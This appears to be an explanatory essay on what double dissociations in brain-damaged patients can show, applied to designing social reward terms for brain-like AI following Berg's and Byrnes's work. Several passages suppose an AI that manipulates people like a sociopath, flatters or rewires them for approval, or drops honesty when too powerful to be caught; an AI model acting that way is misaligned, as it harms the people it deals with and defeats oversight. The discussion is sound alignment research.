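# Limits of inferring engineering components from clinical dissociations

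## Double dissociations and the steps from patient to machine

Cognitive neuropsychology studies people with brain damage or other disorders of thinking to learn how the ordinary mind works. Its researchers look for cases in which a person loses one ability and keeps another, such as two kinds of memory. They most value the double dissociation, in which two patients show opposite losses. Since the field emerged in the 1960s, they have used double dissociations to argue that particular abilities, especially in memory and reading, depend on separate components.

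Some AI researchers hope to use the same kind of evidence in engineering. They expect that future AI systems may learn roughly as a brain does, and they would like such systems to care about people. One of them is Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has proposed a specific brain circuit for human social drives. Humans already have social motives, so a designer who knew the components of those motives could try to copy them. Psychopathy, Williams syndrome and amygdala damage seem to reveal these components, because each changes social behaviour in its own way and can look like the loss of a single component in an otherwise normal person.

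That reading relies on the neuropsychologist's argument and on several further inferences, which neuropsychologists did not need because they were not trying to build anything.

### Two patients with opposite memory losses

Henry Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M., had epileptic seizures from the age of ten. When drugs failed to control them, the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, though he could still hold information in mind for about thirty seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, a history of such cases. On a digit span test, which measures how many spoken digits a person can repeat immediately, he scored a normal six forwards and five backwards.

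H.M.'s case was a single dissociation, in which a patient does badly on one task and normally, or much less badly, on another. Taken alone, it did not show that he had two independent memory systems. In the leading model of the 1960s, information passed through a short-term store on its way into long-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed, plus something more. H.M. might have lost only that additional part. But the model also made a risky prediction, that anyone who lost short-term memory would lose the ability to form long-term memories too.

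K.F.'s case contradicted that prediction. *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes him as a man of 28 who had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier and been unconscious for ten weeks. His digit span was two, and on bad trials it fell to one or none. He repeated single numbers without error, but got only 12 of 20 pairs and one of 20 strings of four right. Yet he learned new material normally. On a standard test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, against an average of 15.7 for people in their twenties. He learned a list of ten words in seven trials, where healthy volunteers took nine on average, and two months later he still recalled seven of them.

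Much of the report tests other explanations for the result. Poor hearing is unlikely, because K.F. made only one error in 80 items when he just had to tap each time a particular number came up in a list, at the same speed. Trouble speaking did not seem to explain it either, because he did no better when he pointed to the numbers on a card than when he said them. He did better with printed digits than spoken ones, getting 19 of 20 printed pairs right, which is why the title specifies *auditory verbal* memory. He also had other impairments. His spelling was at the level of a six-year-old, and his verbal IQ was 79, against 113 for non-verbal tasks. A patient can have such problems and still show a dissociation, because a dissociation is a claim about the relation between two tasks.

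H.M. and K.F. form a double dissociation because each does well on a task that the other does badly on. Groups of patients can form one too. In *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Baddeley (2021) recalls testing amnesic patients with Elizabeth Warrington, who had told him that they forgot at once if anyone interrupted them. The tests showed that they forgot at the normal rate over the first seconds. These patients and patients like K.F. formed a double dissociation between groups, which made it hard to defend the view that everything enters long-term memory through one short-term store.

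The later case of P.V. complicates the simple account. P.V., an Italian woman, had a very selective loss of verbal short-term memory after a stroke. She learned pairs of Italian words at a normal rate, but she learned none of eight Russian words in the time every comparison subject took to learn all eight. Her long-term learning was therefore intact for words she already knew and badly impaired for new sounds. Whether researchers classify an ability as spared depends on which tests they think to give.

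### From Teuber's term to a standard of evidence

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 to address a question about where abilities are located in the brain. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell visual patterns apart, but this alone does not show that the area is specifically visual. Teuber argued that showing the same patients could still tell objects apart by touch was not enough either, because both abilities might depend on the same tissue, with vision more easily impaired by damage. He also wanted a patient with damage elsewhere who had lost touch discrimination but kept vision, so his definition required two different lesion sites.

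The psychologists who founded cognitive neuropsychology in the following decades dropped that requirement. They cared much more about the components of the mind than about where in the brain those components were. The philosopher Martin Davies traces the change in *Double Dissociation* (2010) and notes that the early findings were unwelcome. When Warrington first suggested that K.F. had lost short-term memory but kept long-term memory, Tim Shallice, who later became her co-author, told her that this was "theoretically impossible".

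Shallice also did more than most to make the double dissociation a standard of evidence, above all in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. He distrusted single dissociations because a difference in difficulty can produce them. In one of his examples, some patients can read common words but not rare ones. A single weakened reading system would fail on rare words first because they are harder, so explaining this pattern does not require separate systems for common and rare words. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact. A patient with the opposite pattern would rule out that simple explanation, because the same task cannot be the harder one for both.

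He then showed that damage to a single system can satisfy this definition. Suppose that tasks A and B draw on the same system, and that performance on A holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on B declines steadily. To take illustrative figures, a mildly damaged patient might score 95 on A and 70 on B, and a severely damaged one 20 on A and 40 on B. The first patient does better on A than on B and the second does the reverse, although the second is worse than the first at both tasks. Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. The first must beat the second on A, and the second must beat the first on B. Different amounts of damage to one such system cannot produce that result, provided that more damage never improves performance. H.M. and K.F. meet this stricter test, since H.M. could repeat far more digits and K.F. could learn far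 more.

By the 2000s two critics, Karalyn Patterson and David Plaut, were describing the double dissociation as the field's "gold standard". Davies thinks this makes its users sound more naive than they were. In his view, they chose the explanation that best fit the evidence while knowing that others remained possible, as other scientists do. But Teuber himself had written of "conclusive proof", and Shallice complained in 1988 that some colleagues had begun to treat the inference almost as a logical deduction.

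### What the argument takes for granted

A researcher must make assumptions about minds in general to infer two components from two patients. The usual reference for these assumptions is Caramazza's *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986), which presents them as conditions that must hold if we are to learn anything about undamaged minds from damaged ones.

One assumption is that the mind consists of modules. A module is a part of a system that does one job largely independently of the rest, like the amplifier in a stereo. This assumption involves two claims, which Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017) list separately in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*. The mind must have such parts, and the brain must be laid out so that local damage can knock out one and leave the others working. The first claim could be true and the second false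 if the modules were spread through the same tissue.

Another assumption is subtraction, that a damaged mind is the normal mind minus the damaged part, with nothing new added. Caramazza called it transparency, and the psychologist Max Coltheart called it subtractivity. Common interpretations of reading disorders depend on it. Some patients can read aloud irregularly spelled words such as "yacht" but not invented ones such as "blint". Others can read the invented words but have trouble with "yacht", often pronouncing it as it is spelled. As Humphreys, Heinke and Yoon explain in *Cognitive Neuropsychology and Computational Modelling*, researchers take those mispronunciations as direct evidence of how the normal spelling-to-sound process works without the store of known words that usually operates alongside it. That makes sense only if the process existed before the injury and still works as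 it did.

The assumption allows for compensation, in which a patient reaches a normal-looking result by a different route. After a left-hemisphere stroke, a person may come to rely on a weaker reading route in the right hemisphere. If that route existed before the stroke, the assumption holds, because nothing new has been added to the system. It fails if the brain reorganises itself into something that no healthy person has. Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that altered brain activity on scans after a stroke is not enough to distinguish these cases. For conditions that begin before birth, the corresponding assumption is residual normality, meaning that everything outside the impaired part developed as usual.

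The last assumption, universality, is that everyone has the same mental organisation, apart from differences in how well the parts work. If H.M.'s and K.F.'s memories had been organised differently before their injuries, the contrast between them would reveal nothing about memory in general. Caramazza concluded from this part of the argument that researchers should study patients one at a time, because two patients with the same diagnosis may have different damage, and averaging their scores can produce a profile that matches no patient.

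Working neuropsychologists mostly treat these assumptions as provisional but supported, because the theories they built from patients have tended to agree with evidence from healthy people. However, the neuropsychologist Martha Farah has questioned whether the mind is as modular as the method requires, and Shallice himself argued in 2015 that the assumption of universality overlooks real differences between people before their injuries.

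### Three conditions that look like a natural experiment

Psychopathy is a personality pattern with no single known cause. Twin studies point to a substantial genetic contribution, and upbringing also seems to matter. Clinicians do not apply the label to children, but its core callous and unemotional traits often appear in childhood. People with marked psychopathy feel little guilt or concern for those they hurt. They lie and manipulate easily, can be superficially charming, and often act impulsively or break the law. Low intelligence is not a feature of psychopathy, and many people with it can accurately describe what their victims feel.

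Williams syndrome results from the loss of a stretch of about 26 genes from one of the two copies of chromosome 7. The loss usually happens by chance when the egg or sperm forms, so the condition is present from conception. It affects the heart, growth and intelligence as well as behaviour. Most people with the syndrome have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, with particular difficulty in spatial tasks. They are also strikingly outgoing. Many children with the syndrome will approach and talk to any stranger, look at faces for a long time, and respond warmly when someone seems upset.

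The amygdala is a small cluster of nerve cells deep in each temporal lobe. Epilepsy surgery, infection or stroke can damage it at any age, generally in one hemisphere. Damage confined to the amygdala on both sides is very rare. Most of the well-known cases are patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease, an inherited disorder that thickens the skin and makes the voice hoarse from early childhood. In some patients, calcium deposits also slowly build up in the amygdala, often while they are still growing up, and most of the brain remains intact. Several of these patients have trouble recognising fear in faces, and some are unusually ready to trust or approach people whom others would avoid. Their general intelligence is usually in the normal range.

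Concern for others, appetite for company and caution towards strangers normally occur together in one person, but they seem to vary separately across psychopathy, Williams syndrome and amygdala damage. In psychopathy concern is weak, while the person may be sociable and a shrewd judge of what others want. Williams syndrome looks like nearly the reverse, with great warmth and poor judgement about whom to trust. Amygdala damage seems to remove caution in particular. Psychopathy and Williams syndrome together resemble a double dissociation, with concern and social judgement as the two tasks. An engineer could easily conclude that concern, sociability and caution are three separate parts.

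### What a reward function is

To see what kind of parts the engineer has in mind, it helps to know how such a machine would learn. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number that rates what just happened, and gradually changes its behaviour so as to collect higher numbers over time. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. For a delivery robot it might be:

reward = 10 × (parcels delivered) − 1 × (minutes taken) − 50 × (collisions)

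Each of the three pieces is a reward term, written separately and added to the total. The formula contains no instructions for steering or opening doors, so the robot has to learn those, and it learns whatever raises the total. If the designers want it to be considerate, they might add a fourth term, *w* × (how comfortable the people nearby appear), where *w* sets how much comfort counts relative to speed. Setting *w* to zero removes this term and leaves the other terms and the learning method unchanged.

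In designs modelled on the brain, the reward function corresponds to innate drives. A baby finds pain bad and food good before it has learned anything, and much of what the child later does grows out of these signals. Designers who take this approach hope that concern for other people also begins as an innate signal, which they could write as a term in the reward function.

### Four steps from a patient to a design

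Consider a man who talks his elderly aunt out of her savings. He is clever and holds down a good job. He can describe accurately and in detail how she will feel when she finds out, but it does not trouble him. A designer takes four inferential steps to conclude that an AI without a "concern" term would behave like this man and that adding the term would prevent it.

The first step is to infer a separate process from behaviour. The man reasons well and understands other people's feelings but does not care about them, so caring must be a different process from reasoning and understanding. Neuropsychologists make the same inference, and it rests on the same assumptions here. The logic of dissociations bears on this step, as do experiments in which researchers disable chosen parts of computer simulations or trained language models and see which abilities fail. The human evidence comes from studies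 of patients with brain lesions and comparisons of psychopathic with non-psychopathic groups.

The next step is from that process to an innate part. The designer supposes that concern depends on something that genes build into every normal brain and that is missing or weak in the nephew. A process can be separate in an adult without being innate. Reading, for example, has its own disorders but is learned. Relevant evidence about causes and timing comes from Williams syndrome, where the missing genes are known, and from amygdala damage at different ages in patients and monkeys.

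Next, the designer goes from an innate part to a reward term. Innate parts of the brain do many jobs, such as directing attention, setting alertness, and detecting faces. The designer now claims that the part missing in the nephew supplies reward, so that people who have it register another person's distress as bad in itself and learn to avoid causing it. If the part instead made people notice distress, it would belong elsewhere in the design. Lesion studies bear on this step when they separate noticing distress from caring about it, and group comparisons do so when they measure how psychopathic people learn from the harm they cause.

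The fourth step leads from the human reward function to an artificial one. Even if human concern rests on a reward term, that term operates alongside many other drives in a person with a body, a childhood and a society. The designer assumes that a similar term, written into a machine with a different history and different abilities, would produce a similar motive. Evidence for this assumption has to come from artificial agents that researchers train with social reward terms added, changed or left out, because patients cannot supply it.

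## Designs for artificial social motives that draw on psychopathy and brain circuits

Cameron Berg and Steven Byrnes have each described in some detail what an AI would need in order to care about people. Berg, an AI alignment researcher, asked what goes wrong in psychopathy and turned the answers into requirements for machines. Byrnes started with the brain and learning algorithms, sketched a circuit that could produce human concern, and only then asked why some people show more of it than others. Berg relies heavily on inferences from patients to machines, while Byrnes needs them much less and his circuit is a counterexample to the inference from separate traits to separate parts.

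### Berg's two deficits and their remedies

Clinicians usually score psychopathy on a checklist of twenty traits and behaviours, which tend to fall into two clusters. One covers emotional detachment and the other antisocial behaviour, including serious misconduct in childhood. In late 2022 Berg proposed that each cluster stems from a single computational peculiarity.

Berg attributed detachment to weak automatic perspective-taking. Most people automatically register what someone else can see, which slows them down when a task asks only for their own view. In the experiment Berg relied on, prisoners with higher psychopathy scores showed less of this interference, although they could take another viewpoint when the task called for it. He argued that this small difference has large consequences, because someone who can choose whether to picture other people's feelings can do it while planning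 a fraud and stop while committing it. The man who talks his elderly aunt out of her savings fits this description.

Berg attributes antisocial behaviour to poor learning from punishment. In a simple computer game, psychopathic offenders learned normally which choices won points but kept making choices that lost them. Berg links this to early childhood. People are most violent between the ages of two and three, and he thinks most children stop hitting because other children then reject them, which hurts. A child who learns little from these small punishments has little reason to stop. The law relies on the same kind of learning in adults, since the state fines people for speeding rather than paying them to keep to the limit.

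Berg compared these two peculiarities to a first principal component, which in statistics is the dimension along which a set of data varies most. He did not claim that they explain all of psychopathy.

Berg advises against ever building an AI agent that lacks automatic perspective-taking or cannot learn from punishment. For perspective-taking, he says developers should train models to predict what people value, both in general and individually, feed those predictions into the agent's decisions, and make sure the agent can never skip this step. He has in mind something people do all the time, as when a dinner guest considers telling his neighbour that a remark was foolish, foresees that this would hurt him, and says something else. Berg's agent would do the same for every available action that might affect someone.

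Foreseeing hurt changes the guest's behaviour only because he counts other people's hurt as bad, and the three requirements do not include this. A torturer who cannot help picturing his victim's pain, and enjoys it, would satisfy all three. The guest's kindness comes from something like a reward for other people's welfare, and a designer cannot learn how to write one from an experiment on perspective-taking.

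Berg also advises developers on what to avoid, but not on what to build. He cites an estimate that about a fifth of American prisoners meet the criteria for psychopathy. By that estimate, most prisoners broke the law without being psychopaths, so a machine free of both deficits could still do a lot of harm.

The requirement about punishment is harder to apply. In ordinary reinforcement learning, punishment is a negative number. The delivery robot learns from a collision the same way it learns from a delivered parcel, so its designers would have to build in the psychopathic pattern on purpose. But Berg predicts that as AI agents' training comes to resemble a lifetime of varied tasks, they will develop separate systems for approaching good things and avoiding bad ones, like those the neuroscientist Jeffrey Gray proposed in the brain. Berg worries that developers will then neglect the avoidance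 system, perhaps because punishing a possibly sentient machine seems cruel, or because it is easier to specify what an agent should do than what it should not. Whether these separate systems will appear depends on learning algorithms, so studies of offenders do not help predict it.

### Broken parts or unusual settings

Byrnes objected to the word "deficit" in Berg's proposal. If most people like scary films and one person does not, nobody concludes that part of his brain is broken. He may just have an unusual level of a trait that everyone has. Byrnes thinks psychopathy might be like that, and he reinterprets both of Berg's findings in that way.

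In the points game, the psychopathic players may have found losses less unpleasant than other players did, or may have enjoyed pressing the key to see what would happen. If so, they learned well from their feelings about the outcomes, but those feelings differed from other players'. Perspective-taking might also be a habit that most people develop over years of practice because thinking about others feels good to them. People who get nothing out of it would never acquire the habit. On this reading, the weak interference that Berg treats as a cause of detachment is a late result of it.

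Byrnes offered this as speculation. Still, both readings fit the offenders' scores, and they suggest quite different designs. An engineer who follows Berg would build a compulsory perspective-taking step and a robust punishment system. One who follows Byrnes would leave the learning machinery alone and look at what the system finds rewarding, and how strongly.

### How Byrnes's circuit works

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes bases his own proposal on a division of the brain into two parts. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genes, and its innate drives serve as a reward function. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts from random connections and learns within a lifetime.

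This division makes sympathy hard to explain. Genes can build a drive to avoid burns because pain nerves always carry the same kind of signal, but they cannot build a drive to avoid an aunt's disappointment this way. The cortex has to learn what an aunt is, and it stores that knowledge in unlabelled patterns. Something has to connect the right pattern to the innate drive. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and the circuit is his attempt to solve it.

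The circuit begins with crude innate detectors. The brainstem, he thinks, contains a detector for skittering spiders that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, and so responds to centipedes too. He proposes similar detectors for human faces, voices, gait and touch. All of them switch on one signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of one's own species.)

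Learned predictors then allow more situations to trigger the flag. A predictor is a small learning system, often in or near the amygdala, that uses whatever the cortex is currently representing to estimate whether some innate signal is about to come on. The innate signal then corrects the estimate. After enough encounters with spiders, the word "spider" alone makes the predictor fire, which can set off the innate alarm. By the same process, the flag comes on when a person thinks about a friend in another city.

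The predictors could easily learn wrong associations. If a spider appeared while someone was daydreaming about a singer, the brain would associate the alarm with the singer unless some other mechanism prevented it. Byrnes therefore proposes that the spider detector forces attention onto the spider, and that the relevant predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing.

Control of attention also makes it possible to register someone else's feelings. One kind of predictor learns to recognise a person's own states, such as stress, from the cortex's model of the body, and it learns only while he is attending to his own body. When the flag comes on, he briefly stops attending to his body. The model of feelings then has no bodily input to match, so it settles on whatever fits the other person in view.

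Byrnes gives the example of Zoe, a tyrannical boss. A predictor that works from vision makes her employee tense whenever she approaches, because their conversations usually go badly for him. The predictor that learned from his own body responds to how Zoe seems to feel. If she looks stressed, his concept of stress becomes active and this predictor fires as it would for his own stress. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem registers the stress as hers. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require the employee to imagine her situation.

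Applied to pleasure and displeasure, this mechanism gives the Steering Subsystem a signal for how happy another person seems to be. Two more quantities determine what the signal is worth. One is a friend–enemy parameter. When it is positive, the other person's pleasure is rewarding and their distress is unpleasant, and when it is negative the signs flip, which produces spite. The other is arousal, meaning a jump in alertness lasting a moment, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. A person may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss and still react far more strongly to the boss's mood. Byrnes draws all this as diagrams. A simplification of them fits on one line:

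social reward = flag × arousal × friend–enemy × perceived pleasure

Let the flag be 0 or 1, let arousal run from 0 to 1, and let the other two run from −1 to +1. A friendly boss who seems pleased might give 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. An equally friendly and pleased neighbour, at an arousal of 0.2, gives 0.06. If the boss were an enemy at −0.5, her pleasure would give −0.24. The formula leaves out some complications that Byrnes suspects, such as extreme arousal being unpleasant in itself. He also explains little about the friend–enemy value, beyond suggesting that people shift towards "friend" when good things happen around them.

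His evidence comes mainly from neuroscience, the behavior of learning algorithms, evolutionary reasoning and everyday experience. In the abstract of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he cites visual detectors in the midbrain, supervised learning in the amygdala, and control of attention and learning rate from the brainstem. He does not base the argument on patients, so doubts about the logic of dissociations do not undermine its basis.

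Byrnes calls his general picture of the brain "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the mechanism for registering feelings, but he describes the specific social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has located the circuit's flag or its friend–enemy neurons. He cites experiments in which rats freed trapped rats only if the two were on friendly terms, but notes that a simpler mechanism would be enough to explain this, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a contented rat.

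### Four rewards from one circuit

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorted the situations in which the circuit produces reward into four kinds, based on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is currently thinking about the person receiving the reward.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
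| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire one |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

The formula has no input for what the other person is thinking about, so Byrnes explains the right-hand column by timing. Eye contact, a face turning toward you, and someone saying "hey" are among the strongest triggers for the flag. At those moments the other person is almost certainly thinking about you, so if they look pleased, they are probably pleased with you. A brain that repeatedly gets reward at such moments learns to want what led up to them, which is other people's good opinion. The circuit that produces compassion therefore also produces a wish for approval.

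The word "reward" can misleadingly suggest four separate circuits, but Byrnes reserves "innate drive" for an actual circuit. To define his four rewards, he imagines listing every thought and situation that triggers a particular drive over a person's life, a list that would fall into loose clusters. Each named reward, such as Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward, is the reward that belongs to one cluster. In a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he adds that the friend and enemy rows probably involve different groups of cells in the hypothalamus. He holds that the two columns come from the same circuit.

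He finds it elegant that a single circuit would explain so much, but says there could equally well have been two, three or seven.

### Opposite people with the same reward code

If compassion and the wish for approval come from one circuit, people with a strong circuit should have plenty of both. Byrnes raises this objection because, in his experience, the two vary somewhat independently, and some people care far more about being admired than about other people's welfare. He answers that the strength of each motive depends on when the circuit fires.

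Suppose two people each have 200 encounters. In 100 encounters the other person is thinking about them, and in the other 100 that person is absorbed in something else. Each firing of the circuit adds one unit of strength to whichever wish fits the occasion.

| | Fires when the other is thinking of them | Fires when the other is not | Wish for approval | Compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90 | 10 |
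| Person 2 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 20 | 80 |

Person 1 grows up craving approval and rather indifferent to other people's troubles. Person 2 grows up compassionate and not very interested in being admired. This is a double dissociation, and it also meets Shallice's stricter test, since person 1 scores higher than person 2 on approval-seeking and lower on compassion. Yet both brains use the same formula, and the circuit fires equally often in each, 100 times in 200 encounters.

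Byrnes describes the kinds of people who might resemble these two. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to a figure at the edge of her vision or a voice across the room, but reacts when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she resembles person 1. He suggests that many autistic people are closer to person 2. He thinks their arousal system is easy to trigger, so they respond to distant voices and passing figures, and find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it.

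A single parameter, how strongly a person's arousal responds to a stimulus, could produce both patterns. Suppose that a glimpsed figure has a strength of 2, eye contact has a strength of 8, and the circuit works properly when arousal is between 5 and 15. If a person's arousal equals the strength of the stimulus, only eye contact works. If it is four times the strength, arousal is 8 for the glimpse and 32 for eye contact, so glimpses work and eye contact is too much. Lowering the parameter therefore weakens compassion and strengthens the wish for approval, which violates the assumption in Shallice's test that more damage never improves performance.

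The two people share a reward term and differ in which encounters trigger it. A researcher who compared them would be right to look for a difference, but wrong to describe it as a compassion component and an approval component. An engineer who made that mistake would write two reward terms and adjust their weights.

In later advice to designers, Byrnes writes that an AI that watches a great deal of video could acquire Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward. The theory implies this because nobody in a video is thinking about the AI. People would have to talk to the AI for it to acquire Approval Reward. Two copies of the same program could therefore differ as much as person 1 and person 2, depending on how their developers trained them.

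All of this shows only that one circuit *can* produce the dissociation, not that it does so in people. The theory implies that people with constitutionally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes says he has not checked this and does not consider it a strong prediction, because other factors probably matter too. Pupil size follows arousal with a delay of about a second, so a researcher could test the prediction by comparing people's pupils when they glimpse a stranger and when a stranger looks at them, and seeing whether the difference correlates with their scores on compassion and concern for status.

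### Many ways to look callous

One can also use the formula to work backward from a callous act to its possible causes. In *Social drives 1* Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to arise, all of which the man with the elderly aunt can illustrate. Suppose that when he pictures her discovering the loss, her distress is −0.8, his arousal is 0.5, and he regards her as a friend at 0.5. The thought then has a value of −0.2 for him. If the money is worth 0.1 to him, he does not take it.

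| What happens | What changes in the formula | Social reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sympathy | nothing | −0.20 |
| He does not think about her | flag is 0 | 0 |
| He thinks about her, but as an account to empty | flag is 0 | 0 |
| He regards her as an enemy | friend–enemy is −0.5 | +0.20 |
| She seems unimportant to him | arousal is 0.05 | −0.02 |
| He persuades himself that she will be glad to help | perceived pleasure is +0.2 | +0.05 |

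In every row but the first, he takes the money. Someone who knew only that he took it could not tell which of those rows he was in, or whether he had the circuit at all. His ability to describe exactly how she will feel makes the last row less likely, but the other four remain possible.

Byrnes also uses these failures to explain how normal people ignore the suffering of slaves, enemies and strangers, and the same person can move from one row to another within an afternoon. People even have a motive to cause these failures. A friend's suffering is unpleasant, so sympathy rewards a person for relieving it, but also for looking away, deciding that the friend deserved it, or concluding that things are not so bad. Byrnes is more interested in why people do not always look away. He attributes this partly to Approval Reward, because it is pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate.

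Callous behaviour can therefore come from too much sympathy as well as too little. Someone who finds other people's distress overwhelming may shut it out so reliably that he looks as cold as someone who never felt it. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. A visitor may pick up one piece, but will sit somewhere else if someone has emptied a whole dumpster on the grass. If an AI behaved callously for this reason, an engineer who raised the weight on sympathy would make the problem worse.

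Byrnes also explains psychopathy, which he usually calls sociopathy, without a missing concern term. He suspects that the root cause is low physiological arousal. Arousal multiplies every term in the formula, so a very low value would weaken sympathy, the wish for approval and spite together, and leave hunger and other drives untouched. He explains cruelty separately, as a way to relieve boredom. If he is right, psychopathy shows the effect of lowering a shared multiplier and cannot reveal how many social motives it multiplies. He presents this as a simple theory that he likes, and it needs the same kind of check as his prediction about extraverts.

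### Intelligent sociopaths and the separation of motive from skill

Byrnes does draw one firm conclusion from clinical cases, that social instincts mainly supply motives and that social skill comes from general learning. Highly intelligent sociopaths lack normal social instincts, yet many of them handle people well, sometimes better than everyone else does. Byrnes argues that an intelligent agent can learn how people work without caring about them, just as a mechanic can learn how a car engine works and make it do what he wants without caring about it.

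He has said that publishing a theory of human social instincts would not make AI much more capable, since a system can be capable without them. He also sees a danger in this. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025) argues that an advanced AI based on reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately write it in, and that nobody yet knows how to do so. Such a system would be capable and would treat people as mechanisms, as a sociopath does. He treats large language models as a separate case because they learn by imitating people and so pick up behaviour typical of Approval Reward. He leaves open whether that behaviour will last as they become more powerful.

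The argument uses only a single dissociation, in which social motives are impaired and social skill is spared. One clear case is enough to show that social skill can exist without normal social motives. But a designer wants to know whether a machine could acquire the skill without those motives, so the case would have to be a person whose social motives were weak from early on. Someone who lost them as an adult, after learning to get along with people, would show only that the skill can survive their loss. Even a lifelong sociopath, though, grew up among people with ordinary motives, who taught him to talk and whose kindness he learned to predict.

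A stronger claim, that motive and skill do not affect each other, would conflict with Byrnes's other views. He proposes a separate innate drive to think about and interact with other people, and says that people with a weak drive pay less attention to others and build less accurate models of them. In his reply to Berg, he likewise says that a lack of reward leads to a lack of practice. A sociopath may make up for the missing practice because manipulation is useful, and a machine might develop its own reasons to study people. The cases therefore support Byrnes's warning that skill can develop without kindness, but they do not show that a designer can change the social terms in a reward function without affecting what else the system learns.

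### What Byrnes would put into a machine

Byrnes turned from explanation to design in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagines that someone has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence, built an AI on the same principles (no such system exists), and asked him what to write in the reward function.

He warns against "slavishly copying" human instincts into an AI, for two reasons. The same drives might have different effects in an AI without a human body, culture and pace of life. Some of the instincts are also bad, such as teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking, which he says nobody should want in an AI.

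Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and thinks designers can and should leave out Schadenfreude and Provocation. The designer would do this by fixing the friend–enemy parameter so that it is always positive, since the two are not separate terms that could be deleted. The enemy row of the table would then never apply. Byrnes thinks sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough for an AI without spite to stand up to bullies.

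But Byrnes's own circuit detects other people's feelings through predictors that learned from one's own, so a machine that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. Leaving out any major emotion might also disturb the way sympathy works. Byrnes suggests that designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find a different way to detect feelings. Finding out what happens when developers remove reward terms requires experiments with artificial agents.

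Byrnes wants both remaining rewards because he distrusts either one alone. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel pleasure, and might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Approval Reward counteracts this, because it leads people to respect others' wishes and take pride in following norms. But an AI that only wanted approval might flatter people, or alter their brains so that they adored it. He thinks some balance between the two exists, but admits he does not know where it lies.

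He also worries that people might be honest mainly because they could get caught, in which case honesty would disappear in a machine too powerful to catch. Looking at his own honesty, he notes that he hates being confused and loves working things out. He suspects that this, combined with Approval Reward, made him admire people who care about truth and then take pride in being one of them. On his account, his honesty grew out of these two things, though an observer might credit him with an innate drive for it. He hopes to reproduce the combination in an AI, and he expects such pride to survive a large difference in power better than fear of getting caught would, though not automatically.

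Before any of this can work, the AI needs concepts of human emotion that the reward function can use. This is the grounding problem again, and Byrnes sees three ways to approach it:

- **Imitate the brain.** The AI has something like human emotions, forms a model of them, and uses that model to recognise feelings in people, as the circuit does.
- **Look inside the network.** The AI watches a great many people, for instance on video, and forms its own concepts of their feelings, which the programmers then find and label.
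- **Build the concepts by hand.** The programmers write this part of the AI's knowledge themselves, as most evolutionary psychologists believe the genes do in people.

Byrnes thinks the hand-built approach hardly makes sense, because the hard part is connecting each emotion with faces, voices and situations, and an AI has to learn those connections. He leans towards looking inside the network, but has a serious reservation about labelling its concepts. If the programmers keep correcting the labels, the AI will eventually meet new situations in which the labels no longer match what they intended. If they stop, the AI's concepts will keep changing and the old labels will come to mean something else. A full account of human emotions would help with either approach, but nobody has one.

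Later stages of the design are more straightforward. Programmers can already detect human faces and speech, so they can build a substitute for the innate detectors, which Byrnes would tune to people and not animals. They could also choose whose approval the AI wants. His favourite version of the plan is an AI that wants to find out the truth and tell people about it. He still expects it to fail, but prefers it because the alternatives look worse.

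His next project would bring him closer to the kind of evidence that Berg uses. He believes that people's personalities differ largely because their innate drives differ in strength, and he wants to use personality research to work out what those drives are. But as the example of the two people shows, even if questionnaires revealed that compassion and the wish for approval vary separately across thousands of people, he couldn't tell from that whether they were two drives of different strengths or one drive that different encounters set off.

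## What follows logically from a double dissociation

Byrnes's circuit can produce two people with opposite traits from one formula, so a double dissociation between two traits cannot prove that each trait has its own part. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what narrower conclusion it does prove.

Ruth cares little about other people's troubles but is careful about whom she trusts. Owen is kind to everyone but trusts people too easily. Both take a test of concern for others and a test of social caution. A typical healthy person scores 1 on each, and a score below 0.8 counts as impaired. Ruth scores 0.65 for concern and 0.85 for caution. Owen scores 0.85 for concern and 0.65 for caution.

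### Why one shared resource cannot explain the pattern

Ruth and Owen cannot differ only in one quantity *r*, such as how well they concentrate, if having more *r* never lowers either score. Ruth scores higher than Owen on caution, so she would need to have more *r*. Her concern score would then be at least as high as his, but it is lower.

The proof holds however hard each test is and however steeply scores fall as *r* decreases. It rules out tiredness, poor concentration and low intelligence as complete explanations.

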